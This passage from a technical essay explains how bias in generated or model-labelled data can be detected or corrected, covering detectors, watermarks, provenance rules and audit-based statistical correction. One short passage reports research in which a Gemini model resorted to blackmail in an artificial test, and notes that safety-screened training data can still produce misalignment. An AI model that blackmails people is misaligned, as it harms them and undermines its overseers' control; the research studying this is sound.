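In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) work out which ones under a simple model of label bias. Each person has a true outcome, favourable or not, and the chance that the dataset records the wrong one depends only on that outcome and the person's sex. They apply the model to small invented datasets that list people's sex, degree and recorded outcome.

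In one dataset, 56% of men and 44% of women have a favourable outcome. These figures could accurately record an unequal world. It is also possible that men and women do equally well, at a shared rate anywhere from one-third to two-thirds, and that label bias created the gap. Favier and colleagues conclude that nobody can determine which is true without prior information or assumptions.

In another dataset, 71% of men and 27% of women succeed. Every man with a doctorate succeeds, and every man with only a bachelor's degree fails. If bias had changed some men's outcomes, there would be exceptions, so the men's true rate must be 71%. Similar reasoning puts the women's true rate between 27% and 41%. This kind of bias therefore can't have produced these records from equal true rates.

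The records rule out one kind of equality, but they fit another, in which men and women with the same degree do equally well. In that case, the dataset records a third of the successful women as failures.

Even the exclusion depends on the assumption that errors are unrelated to a person's degree. A language model could easily underrate women with doctorates more than other women. *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019) notes that when the error rate can vary from case to case, nobody can recover it from the flawed labels without a further assumption. Researchers often assume that the data contains anchor points, cases whose true class is almost certain.

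### Two tests of the lending model

Suppose the lender sets aside a fifth of the data for testing, as is usual, including 200 of the 1,000 records for group B. About 128 of those 200 records, or 64%, show a repaid loan. This matches the model's prediction, so the model looks well calibrated. A test set ten times as large, drawn from the same mixture, would only make the lender more confident in the wrong number.

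The test reveals that the model refuses everyone in B, including the 128 people whose records show repayment. But it also makes the refusals seem justified, because B's measured repayment rate is below the lender's 75% cut-off. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) points out this weakness in many popular fairness measures, which compare predictions with the labels in an evaluation set and assume those labels are right.

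Now suppose the lender finds 100 other real borrowers from B and learns that 80 of them repaid. The standard error, the typical random error of such a sample, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{100}} = 0.04,$$

or 4 percentage points. The gap between 80% and the model's 64% is four times as large. If B's true rate were 64%, fewer than one sample in a thousand would contain 80 or more people who repaid. These 100 records expose an error that 200 records from the original dataset appeared to rule out.

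The lender may have trouble getting those records once the model is in use. If nobody in B receives a loan, the lender will have no new repayment data for B. The lender would have to find older loans, obtain another lender's files or approve some applicants whom the model rejects.

van Breugel, Qian and van der Schaar (2023), in *Synthetic Data, Real Errors*, measured how misleading the usual kind of test can be. They trained a generator of tables, CTGAN, on five datasets. They then trained a classifier on part of each synthetic dataset and tested it both on the rest of that dataset and on real records that the generator had never used.

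| Dataset | Score on synthetic test data | Score on real test data |
|---|---|---|
| Moons (artificial shapes) | 0.892 | 0.775 |
| Circles (artificial shapes) | 0.819 | 0.508 |
| Census income | 0.784 | 0.785 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.877 | 0.711 |
| Covid-19 | 0.832 | 0.912 |
| Mean | 0.841 | 0.738 |

On Circles, a classifier that was barely better than guessing appeared to work well when tested on synthetic data. The synthetic test was accurate for census income and too pessimistic for Covid-19. A developer without real records can't tell which of these cases applies.

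Van Breugel and colleagues explain the inflated scores as a form of data leakage. If a generator has learned accidental patterns from its own training data, those patterns appear in both the training and test parts of the synthetic dataset. The classifier learns them in training, and they raise its test score.

The same leakage can lead a developer to choose the wrong model. On real prostate cancer records, logistic regression was the best of seven types of classifier, and XGBoost, a more complex method, came fourth. The test on synthetic data ranked XGBoost first and logistic regression fourth.

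As a remedy, van Breugel and colleagues trained several generators separately, trained the classifier on one generator's data and tested it on data from the others. With 20 generators, the mean score was 0.724, much closer to the real 0.738, and the ranking of the seven classifiers was correct. This works when the generators make different mistakes. All 20 had the same design and learned from the same real data, so the method can't expose an error they share. If each had learned from files that understated repayment in B, they would all reproduce the understated rate.

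### Detectors of generated text

Generators leave statistical traces that a developer could use to find the synthetic examples in a dataset, even if nobody has labeled or watermarked them.

This limits the argument, though a detector needs more than the dataset it examines, because its developers train or calibrate it on text whose origin they already know. Visokay and colleagues compared several detectors for their web study, and the table gives results for the three most relevant here. The detection rates come from benchmark texts written mostly by models from around 2023.

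| Detector | Generated English text detected | Generated text in other languages detected | False alarms on a sample of 20,100 pages from before 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Pangram | 72% | 36% | 1,593 |
| Binoculars | 73% | 15% | – |
| Pangram 4 | about 87% | 71% | 2 |

Pangram 4 charges by the word, so Visokay and colleagues ran it only on samples. The free detectors are more realistic for filtering billions of pages. If 33% of English pages contain generated text and a developer deletes every page that Open Pangram flags, about 13% of the remaining pages will still contain generated text. With Pangram 4, about 6% would. For pages in other languages, Open Pangram would lower the share only from 17% to about 12%.

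These estimates assume that detection rates on benchmarks carry over to web pages. Combining detectors helps less than it might, because they tend to miss the same generated texts. The misses of Open Pangram and Binoculars had a 0.27 correlation on one English benchmark.

False alarms also depend on who wrote the text. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tested detectors on academic writing that non-native English speakers produced before ChatGPT. One method flagged 0.2% of the documents, another flagged 25%, and several flagged almost all of them. A developer who filtered with a poor detector would remove real writing by non-native speakers, and so would add a coverage bias while trying to remove the generator's bias.

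Text that mixes human and AI writing is even harder to detect. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on university admissions essays from before ChatGPT. The detectors labelled very few of these essays as AI-written, but the false alarm rate rose when "mixed" labels were also counted. A developer who wants to catch lightly edited text therefore has to accept more false alarms on human writing.

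### Origin and bias are different questions

Even a perfect detector of generated text would show only where a record came from. Deleting all generated text would remove the accurate records along with the biased ones, and would leave every biased human record in place.

Knowing which records were generated does help if enough real ones remain. With a perfect detector, the lender could separate the 200 real records for B from the 800 generated ones and see that 80% of the real borrowers repaid, compared with 60% of the generated ones. The real records would then serve as independent evidence. If all 1,000 records were generated, the lender would learn only that the dataset had no real records to compare them with.

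Machine-generated labels are harder to detect than machine-generated prose because labels have no style. A single "repaid" from a language model looks exactly like a "repaid" from a bank's files. When a model labels real examples, a text detector finds human writing throughout the dataset, even though the model produced every label.

Reading the content can also miss problems. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi et al., Anthropic, 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

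Engels and Nanda at Google DeepMind (*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, 2026) found a similar problem with traits that nobody had planted. They studied a Gemini model that got confused about the date and resorted to blackmail in an artificial test, and traced both traits largely to the teacher model that had written its fine-tuning answers. Dropping certain prompts from the training data left the traits in place, but having a different model answer those prompts removed them. They still don't know which features of the data carried the traits past the filters, though subliminal learning is one explanation they considered.

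### What outside knowledge can reveal

A language model has usually been trained on other text before a developer fine-tunes it on generated biographies. If that text included labour statistics showing that 12% of nurses are men, the model could in principle detect that the biographies underrepresent men, at only 4% of nurses. Strong student models that overcome their teachers' errors rely on such earlier training.

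In that case, though, the evidence comes from statistics on real nurses, which reached the model separately from the biographies. Training also may not preserve that knowledge, since the model lowers its loss by matching the biographies.

A person or model can detect an error only if it conflicts with information they already have. A borrower aged 190 would look wrong to anyone, but a repayment rate of 64% is ordinary. The lender would need to know B's real rate to find it suspicious, but it added generated records because it had so few real ones for B.

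Favier and colleagues describe a widely used US health care algorithm that estimated how much care patients needed by predicting what they would cost. Cost was a biased label for need because hospitals and insurers had historically spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. As a result, Black patients were on average sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The cost records could be entirely accurate, and the algorithm would have passed a test against more of them. Researchers found the bias by using a separate measure, how sick the patients were.

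### Asking a second model

A developer without real records could use another model to check the first one's output. This helps to the extent that the two models make different mistakes, since the second model will approve any errors it shares with the first.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often this happens. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the share of false claims that both accept is

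$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Suppose each model accepts 10% of false claims. If their errors are independent, 1% of false claims get past both. With a correlation of 0.3, the share is 3.7%.

Measured correlations are often that high or higher. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did pairs of accurate models with different developers and designs. Better models may therefore be worse at catching each other's remaining mistakes.

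Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the one that supplied the key, because every mistake they shared with it counted as a correct answer.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, so disagreement among them was a useful sign of error. But a developer without an answer key wouldn't know which model was right.

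In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models from different companies forecast the answers to 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3.

Adding more models brings quickly diminishing returns. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the equivalent number of independent votes is

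$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the number above 2.6.

All nine model judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, and on 29 of those they gave the same wrong answer. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed, so some of the judges' "errors" are defensible readings. But question difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy, depending on how finely Kohli grouped the questions.

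### Shared errors without a contradiction

Contradictions in models' answers can sometimes reveal errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues asked models to judge pairs of claims of which exactly one had to be true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models accept both claims, they must both be wrong about the same one.

If both models instead accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and, without an answer key, look just like correct ones. Gorbett and colleagues prove that the rate of shared contradictions is the highest lower limit on shared error that the answers alone can guarantee. In their tests on 15 open models, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, while contradictions established a rate of at least 11%.

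Choosing models from different families made little difference. When the researchers read the models' verdicts from their internal activations, using different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the verdicts, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The activations did contain some clues to shared errors. On familiar kinds of claim, a detector ranked a shared error above a correct agreement 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On unfamiliar datasets, this fell to between 64% and 66%. Training the detector also required claims already known to be true or false.

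For the lending data, a second model trained on the same 1,000 records would also predict a repayment rate of about 64%. A model with access to other lenders' files might predict a different rate, but the difference would come from those files.

### What makes a record independent

A generator's bias cannot be detected from the synthetic data alone, however much of it there is, if an accurate dataset from some other plausible world would look the same. With enough independent real records from the target population, the bias becomes detectable. In the lending example, 100 records were plenty to detect the 16-point error, but a 2-point error would take about 1,600 to stand out by two standard errors.

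A record is independent for this purpose only if the generator didn't produce, label or select it. The lender can't use loan files that a model has filtered for plausibility, because the filter may have removed the borrowers who contradict it. Crowd workers who paste in chatbot answers can't provide an independent check on a chatbot either.

People can also have the same biases as the models they check. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) considers the common practice of measuring AI judges' errors against an outside reference set. If the people who built the reference set share the judges' biases, the measurement is wrong without any warning. The paper offers tests for this, but they rest on a model of the errors whose central assumption nobody can test.

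The records must also measure the right outcome and cover the right people. The health-care algorithm would have passed a check against any number of real bills. Similarly, records from a thousand new borrowers in group A would not reveal the error about group B. Once a lender has suitable records for group B, it can also use them to estimate how much to correct the model.

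## Marking and disclosing generated data

When data is generated, whoever runs the generator knows which records it produced. Later, detectors that don't rely on marks miss many of these records and can't recognise generated labels. The information therefore has to accompany the data, as signed metadata attached to a file, a statistical pattern in the content, or a document describing the whole dataset.

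### Signed metadata

The main standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, which calls the result Content Credential. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) explains how software builds one:

1. The software writes statements about the file, called assertions, such as when someone made it and with what tool.
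2. It computes a hash of the content, a short string of characters that changes if anything in the content changes, and adds this to the assertions.
3. It lists the assertions in a claim and signs the claim with a private key.

Anyone can check the signature and recompute the hash. If even one pixel has changed since the signing, the new hash won't match the signed one.

For generated data, the most important statement is the source type. One value means that a trained model produced the whole file, and another means that a model altered or added to existing material. A credential can also record that AI wrote paragraphs three to five of a section in a PDF, and it can store the prompt, the random seed and any reference images. A separate assertion describes the model, but only the type of model is mandatory, such as "diffusion" in one of C2PA's examples. The model's name is optional, and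 the guide describes no field for known biases.

A valid signature shows who made the statements in a credential and that nobody has changed them since, but not that they are true. In C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification, trust depends on the signer's identity, so a company that signs a generated image as a photograph still produces a valid credential.

A credential is stored inside a file or in a separate file beside it, and developers who build training sets often keep neither file. When they extract the text of a web page or copy a paragraph into a table, they don't copy the credential with it.

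### Watermarks in text

A watermark is a pattern in the words, so it survives copying. Google researchers proposed one in 2011 to protect training data. Google's translation system learned partly from translated pages on the web, some of which were its own output. The researchers had the system choose, from several translations of similar quality, one whose hash contained more 1s than chance would produce. They could then recognise such translations on the web and leave them out of the next training set.

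A common method for language models adjusts the odds of each word (strictly, each token) as the model writes:

1. A secret key and the preceding word determine a pseudo-random half of the vocabulary, called the green words. After a different word, a different half is green.
2. The software adds a constant $\delta$ to the model's score for every green word. If the green words together had a probability of $p$, they now have

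$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\delta}}{p\,e^{\delta}+1-p}.$$

3. The model draws its next word from the adjusted probabilities, and the software repeats the process for the word after that.

With $\delta = 2$, the watermark raises a green share of 50% to 88%, but a share of 1% to only 7%. It therefore mainly affects choices between words that fit about equally well, such as "begin" and "start". Computer code offers fewer such choices, so its watermark is weaker.

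To test a text, someone with the key works out which words were green at each position and counts how many the text contains. A writer who doesn't know the key will use green words about half the time. If $G$ of $T$ words are green, the number of standard deviations above that expectation is

$$z = \frac{G - T/2}{\sqrt{T/4}}.$$

A 200-word text with 130 green words has a $z$ of 4.2. Fewer than one unmarked text in 50,000 would score that high. This false alarm rate follows from the random division of the vocabulary, so a non-native speaker's prose should be no more likely to be flagged than anyone else's. That is a clear advantage over detectors that judge style. However, only the holder of the key, or someone using the holder's tool, can run the test.

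Very short outputs, such as the one-word label "repaid", can't carry a usable watermark. Sixteen green words in a row occur by chance once in 65,536 texts, so a text needs at least 16 words to reach that level of confidence.

Editing also weakens the mark. A word is sure to stay green only if neither it nor the word before it changes. If an editor replaces 40% of the words at random, only 36% of adjacent word pairs remain intact ($0.6 \times 0.6$), and the $z$ of the 200-word text falls from 4.2 to 1.5. A text ten times as long would still have a $z$ of 4.8 after the same edits. Translation replaces all the words, so it removes this kind of watermark from a text of any length.

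### Traces in models trained on watermarked output

A watermark is a deliberate bias in the generator's choice of words, and a downstream model can inherit it like any other bias. Suppose 70% of the words in a watermarked text are green and such texts make up 5% of a training set. The weighted average of marked and unmarked text is then 51% green. That excess is invisible in a paragraph, but in about 45,000 words written by the downstream model it would give a $z$ of 4.2. (This simplifies matters, because the model picks up the preference mainly after words that preceded green ones in the marked text.)

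In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) showed that watermarked text can leave a detectable trace in models trained on it. They call such watermarks radioactive. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), which has a chapter on the same work, reports a p-value below $10^{-5}$ when as little as 5% of the fine-tuning text was watermarked, meaning that chance alone would produce such strong evidence less than once in 100,000 tests. In the most realistic settings, Sander and colleagues found it difficult to show that a model had trained on another model's output if that output had no watermark.

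Later work extended the idea to images. *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models* (2025) counts a watermark as radioactive if, after a second generator trains on a watermarked generator's images, the detector still finds the watermark in the second generator's images. *BitMark* (2025) reports a watermark that passes this test for models that build an image piece by piece. It also cites findings that the test was failed by the watermarks then available for diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise.

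*SERUM* (2026) reports the first watermark to pass the test for diffusion models. The researchers marked images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and trained other generators on them. They then set the detector so that it would wrongly flag 1% of unmarked images.

| Model trained on the marked images | Training method | Share of its images in which the detector found the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Low-rank adapter | 52.3% |
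| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Full fine-tuning | 77.1% |
| SANA | Full fine-tuning | 96.8% |

Tables of records, such as the loan files in the lending example, are harder to mark. According to *RaMark* (2026), earlier watermarks for generated tables disappeared when someone trained a new generator on the marked table and used it to produce a new table. The paper's method builds the mark into the data's distribution as faint wave-like relationships. A new generator has to reproduce these to stay faithful to the table, so an attacker can't remove the mark without making the data less useful. The paper tests this on two real datasets. The mark still distorts the data slightly, and a downstream model learns that distortion.

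These traces help the owner of a generator more than they help a downstream developer. They can show that a finished model was trained on marked output, but they don't identify which records in its training set were generated. A developer could use them to check a model before using it as a generator, if the watermark's owner shares the key or runs the test.

Inheritance also makes it harder to tell which model wrote a text. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) found that student models trained to imitate a watermarked teacher learned to write text with the teacher's watermark. A watermark in a new document may therefore come from the original generator, from a model trained on its output, or from someone who copied the watermark to make harmful text look like a competitor's.

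### Dataset documentation

In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, like the ones manufacturers supply with electronic components. It covers who made the dataset and why, what each record represents, how the makers collected and labelled the records, and which uses they advise against. Unlike a watermark or a source-type field, a datasheet can describe known biases. For the lending data, it could state how many of group B's records were synthetic and how much their repayment rate differed from that of the real records.

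A single document for a whole dataset still doesn't show which records were generated. A developer can solve this by adding a column that names the generator, its version and the prompt for each row. This also works for one-word labels, which can't carry a watermark. But the information is lost if anyone who later merges, filters or translates the data drops the column. The Portuguese corpus described earlier drew on 15 datasets, so its developers depended on 15 earlier teams for this information.

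Documentation can also be wrong without the developer knowing, for example when crowd workers secretly use chatbots. C2PA's standard lets a developer sign a hash of each folder in a training set. The signature ties the documentation to an exact version of the data but can't correct errors in it.

### The European marking duty

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply.

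A voluntary code explains how providers can comply. Independent experts drafted it, the Commission published it on 10 June 2026, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content*. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the code adequate. Signatories can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, but under the amending regulation such codes don't create a legal presumption of compliance.

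IPTC, which sets metadata standards for the news industry, describes the code's main measures. Signatories add digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark to their output, and may also keep a log of it. IPTC considers C2PA's technology the only one that fits the metadata requirement. Further detail about provenance is optional. Signatories also agree not to strip existing metadata from material that their systems take in and transform into an output. As worded, this commitment covers a picture a user uploads for editing, but not a page a developer collects for training.

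The Act requires marking to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable as far as is technically feasible, but IPTC notes that no current technique meets all four criteria. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detection tools work together. Until then, checking an unlabelled image for watermarks means trying each company's detector in turn, which is poorly suited to screening a web crawl.

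The duty also leaves out much of the data that passes bias from one model to another. In its guidelines on Article 50, the European Commission (2026) excludes the following:

- single words, image captions, data labels and other short sequences of letters or numbers
- source code, including the comments in it
- output that passes only between machines, without people seeing it
- AI translations, which it classes with spelling corrections as minor alterations

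The exclusion of data labels covers a model's quality scores for web pages and its judgments of which of two answers is better. Examples that one model writes solely to train another, inside an automated pipeline, would probably be excluded as output between machines. Short lists of numbers needn't be marked either, although such lists passed on the preference for owls. Providers also needn't mark machine translations, the kind of text that filled the Greenlandic Wikipedia and that Google's researchers wanted to mark in 2011.

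These exclusions follow from the duty's purpose, which is to protect people from deception. The Commission lists researchers, journalists, online platforms and rights holders among those who benefit from marking, but not developers who assemble training data. A rewritten or summarised article does need a mark if people will see it. But providers needn't record the content's full history, and the Commission only encourages platforms to preserve the marks.

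### Summaries of training data

Other rules require developers to describe what they trained on. Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content using a template that the Commission issued in July 2025. In a section on synthetic data made by the provider or on its behalf, the provider states which types of data it generated and which models it used, naming those that are on the market. Generated text collected in a web crawl goes under scraped data, where the provider lists the main sites it scraped.

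The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the consolidated text reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

Since 1 January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 3111* has required developers of generative systems to post documentation online about their training data. Developers must disclose whether they used synthetic data generation, according to LexBlog's *California Enacts Additional Generative AI Bills Touching on Training Data* (2024). The law covers systems released since the start of 2022 and available to people in California, whether free or paid. Systems used solely for data security, and those that federal agencies use for national defence, are exempt.

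The bill (California, 2024) defined synthetic data generation as using "seed data" to create artificial data with some of the seed data's statistical characteristics. This definition fits a generator of loan records well, but it is less clear whether it includes a biography written from a one-line prompt or a model's ratings of real web pages.

The table shows what each rule gives a developer who comes across a particular record and wants to know its origin.

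| Rule | Does it show that a model produced this record? | Does it name the model? | Does it give known biases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU marking duty | Yes, if the duty covers the record and the mark survives | Not required | No |
| EU code of practice | Yes, under the same conditions | Optional | No |
| EU summary of training content | No, it describes the training data as a whole | Often, but not record by record | No |
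| California's disclosure law | No, it describes the training data as a whole | Not required | No |

The EU summary may be more useful for choosing a generator than for checking a dataset. If a provider names the models that generated its training data, a developer can avoid using the same model to generate a student model's training data and to judge its output, which reduces preference leakage. California's law allows a provider to answer the question about synthetic data without naming any model.

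### Unmarked data and unmeasured bias

The absence of a mark is weak evidence that a person wrote something. Suppose a third of the pages in a crawl contain generated text and half of those still have a readable mark. If a developer deletes every marked page, 20% of the remaining pages will contain generated text. Most generated pages from before the European duty will also stay unmarked, and crawlers will keep collecting them.

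Watermarks are harder to enforce on open models because anyone who downloads the parameters also controls the software that picks each word, and can switch the watermark off. Researchers have tried to train the watermark into the parameters instead, but *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* found that models lost it after fine-tuning on ordinary text.

The European duty doesn't fully close this gap. *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, notes that the duty applies to AI systems rather than to models. Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* adds that open-source systems must comply, but that the guidelines treat open-source components, such as a standalone model, differently. Many of the generators in the experiments on inherited bias were open models that researchers ran themselves.

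Filtering by marks can change which bias a downstream model inherits. If large companies mark their output and users of open models don't, a filter removes the companies' text and leaves the open models' text. The training data then contains a smaller share of generated text, but what remains comes from a narrower set of models, whose biases may be worse.

A perfect mark, like a perfect detector, would show a record's origin but not its bias. The mark becomes much more useful if it includes the model's name, version, prompt and settings, because a developer can then run the same generator again and compare a large sample of its output with real records. That comparison could help the developer decide how to treat every record generated in the same way. However, the C2PA standard and the European code leave these details optional.

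European law will require providers of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess creditworthiness, to look for harmful biases in their data and correct them. The July amendment postponed this duty to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and similar uses.

The same amendment allows providers to process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias, but only if other data, "including synthetic or anonymised data", isn't sufficient. If all of a lender's records for an ethnic group came from one generator, the lender would have a strong argument for using real records.

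## Correcting generated data with a sample of real records

A lender has the files of 10,000 real borrowers but doesn't know who repaid, so it has a language model read each file and guess. The model labels 60% of the borrowers as having repaid. The lender then picks 100 of them at random and gets their real repayment histories from a bank. Of the 100, 80 repaid, but the model labeled 20 of those 80 as not having repaid. The model was right about the 20 who didn't repay.

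The lender could estimate the repayment rate from the audit alone, which gives 80% with a standard error of 4 percentage points. But the model's labels still hold some information about the 9,900 unaudited borrowers, and the lender can use it without taking on the bias.

### The corrected average

The corrected estimate starts from the real rate in the audit and adjusts it:

$$\hat\theta = \bar y_{\text{audit}} + w\left(\bar g_{\text{full}} - \bar g_{\text{audit}}\right).$$

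Here $\bar y$ is an average of real outcomes, $\bar g$ is an average of generated labels, and $w$ is a weight. The difference in brackets shows whether the audit drew unusual borrowers. Suppose the model labelled 60% of all borrowers as having repaid, but only 50 of the 100 audited borrowers. The audit would probably contain too many bad risks, so the formula would raise the estimate. Over many random audits, this difference averages zero, so the generator's bias cancels out for any weight chosen in advance.

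In the example, both generated rates are 60%, so the estimate is 80% whatever the weight. The weight still affects the random error. Each audited borrower contributes $y - wg$, and the estimate is more precise when this quantity varies less:

$$\text{standard error} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(y-wg)}{100} + \frac{w^2\,\mathrm{Var}(g)}{10{,}000}}.$$

| Audited borrowers | Number | $y - wg$ with weight 0 (audit alone) | With weight 1 | With weight 0.5 |
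|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid, labelled "repaid" | 60 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Repaid, labelled "not repaid" | 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Didn't repay, labelled "not repaid" | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Variance | | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Standard error | | 4.0 points | 4.0 points | 3.2 points |

With a weight of 1, the lender gains nothing from the generated labels. With a weight of 0.5, the standard error falls to about 3.2 points. An audit alone would need about 160 borrowers to be that precise, so the 10,000 generated labels add as much precision as auditing about 60 more borrowers.

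The best weight is about one half because, for yes-or-no labels, it almost exactly equals the difference in actual repayment rates between the two labelled groups. In the audit, everyone labelled "repaid" had repaid, and so had half of those labelled "not repaid", a difference of 50 percentage points.

More generated labels would hardly help. Even an unlimited supply would only multiply the variance of the estimate by $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between real and generated labels. Here $\rho^2$ is 0.375, so the 100 audited cases combined with generated labels can never give a more precise estimate than 160 audited cases alone.

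After the correction, the size of the generator's bias matters less than how well its labels separate different kinds of cases. Suppose a second model also gets 80% of the labels right but makes the same number of mistakes in each direction, so its average is correct. Its labels would be worth only about 16 extra audited cases, because they are worse than the biased model's labels at separating good borrowers from bad ones.

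The method needs real borrowers whom the model has labelled. In the earlier lending example, the generator invented the borrowers too, so the generated outcomes had no real outcomes to be paired with. After a lender corrects these invented records for bias, adding them to the audit does not make it more precise.

### Two general methods

Survey statisticians have long used formulas like this one. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives a general version that also covers medians, other quantiles and regression coefficients. It works with any model, regardless of its accuracy. The original method fixed the weight at 1, so poor predictions could make the result less precise than the audit alone. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) instead estimates the best weight from the data, which makes the result at least as precise as the audit alone with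 large samples.

A lender without a ready-made model can use the variant in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which trains the predictor on the audited cases and still gives valid results. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) applies the weighted formula to evaluation, where human judgements are the main expense.

Social scientists often want to know how a label varies with other features, such as whether one party's supporters post more hate speech. For this, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) proposed design-based supervised learning in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*. They replace each label with a corrected value,

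$$\tilde y_i = \hat g_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(y_i - \hat g_i),$$

where $R_i$ is 1 if someone audited case $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the chance that the audit would include it. In the lending example, that chance is 1 in 100. If $\hat g_i$ is the model's raw label, each of the 20 missed repayments adds 100 to the total, because it stands for about 100 such errors in the whole set. The 6,000 repayments that the model found and the 2,000 that the audit adds make 8,000, or 80%.

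The corrected values are right only on average and aren't sensible labels for individual borrowers, since one of them is 100 on a scale from 0 to 1. Egami and colleagues normally compute $\hat g_i$ with a second model trained on other audited cases to predict the true label from the generated one. This model serves the same purpose as the weight.

The method was tested on 17 datasets of texts labelled by the language model Flan-UL2. The aim was to estimate how common each category was. The table shows the typical error (root mean square, in percentage points) for four of the tasks.

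| Task | Accuracy of the model's labels | Error with the model's labels alone | Error with 100 human labels alone | Error with both, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 77.6% | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Emotion | 70.3% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Toxicity | 56.6% | 34.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Hate speech | 35.9% | 10.1 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

Compared with human labels alone, the correction helped most where the model's labels were fairly accurate. On emotion, the uncorrected labels gave the estimate closest to the true value, because their bias of 2 points happened to be smaller than the random error from using only 100 human labels. But a researcher without human labels couldn't have known that. The uncorrected labels also gave a false sense of precision. Their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 67% of the time for emotion and less than 1% of the time for misinformation, while the corrected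 intervals contained it 94% and 96% of the time.

Even highly accurate generated labels need a correction. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, 90% of the generated labels were right, yet the 95% confidence intervals from a regression on them contained the true value only 40% of the time.

### Why the audit must be random

Both methods rest on the audit being a random sample of the cases in question. Suppose the lender audits 100 borrowers who answer the phone, and such people are more reliable than most. It finds that 90 of them repaid and that the model labelled 70 as having repaid. With a weight of 0.5, the estimate is

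$$90\% + 0.5\,(60\% - 70\%) = 85\%.$$

The generated labels show that these borrowers are unusual, but in this case they remove only half of the error.

Design-based supervised learning requires the researcher to know each case's chance of selection, and that chance can't be zero. A lender that has repayment records only for applicants it approved can't correct its labels for the kinds of people it always refuses. An audit of last year's borrowers may also be wrong about this year's. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their method to some such shifts, but the basic version assumes that the audited cases and the full set come from the same population. It also assumes that the model wasn't trained on either set, since a model trained on the audited answers will be more accurate on those cases than on others.

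The chance of selection can vary from case to case, which helps with small groups. If 200 of the 10,000 borrowers belong to group B, a simple random audit of 100 will include about two of them, far too few to measure a bias against B. The lender could instead audit 50 borrowers from each group, which would give it 50 real outcomes for B. In the overall average, each error found in B would then count 4 times and each error in A 196 times.

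### What happens without the correction

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 93 papers on labelling text with language models. Of these, 85 recommended the practice, and more than half of those 85 did not address validating the labels.

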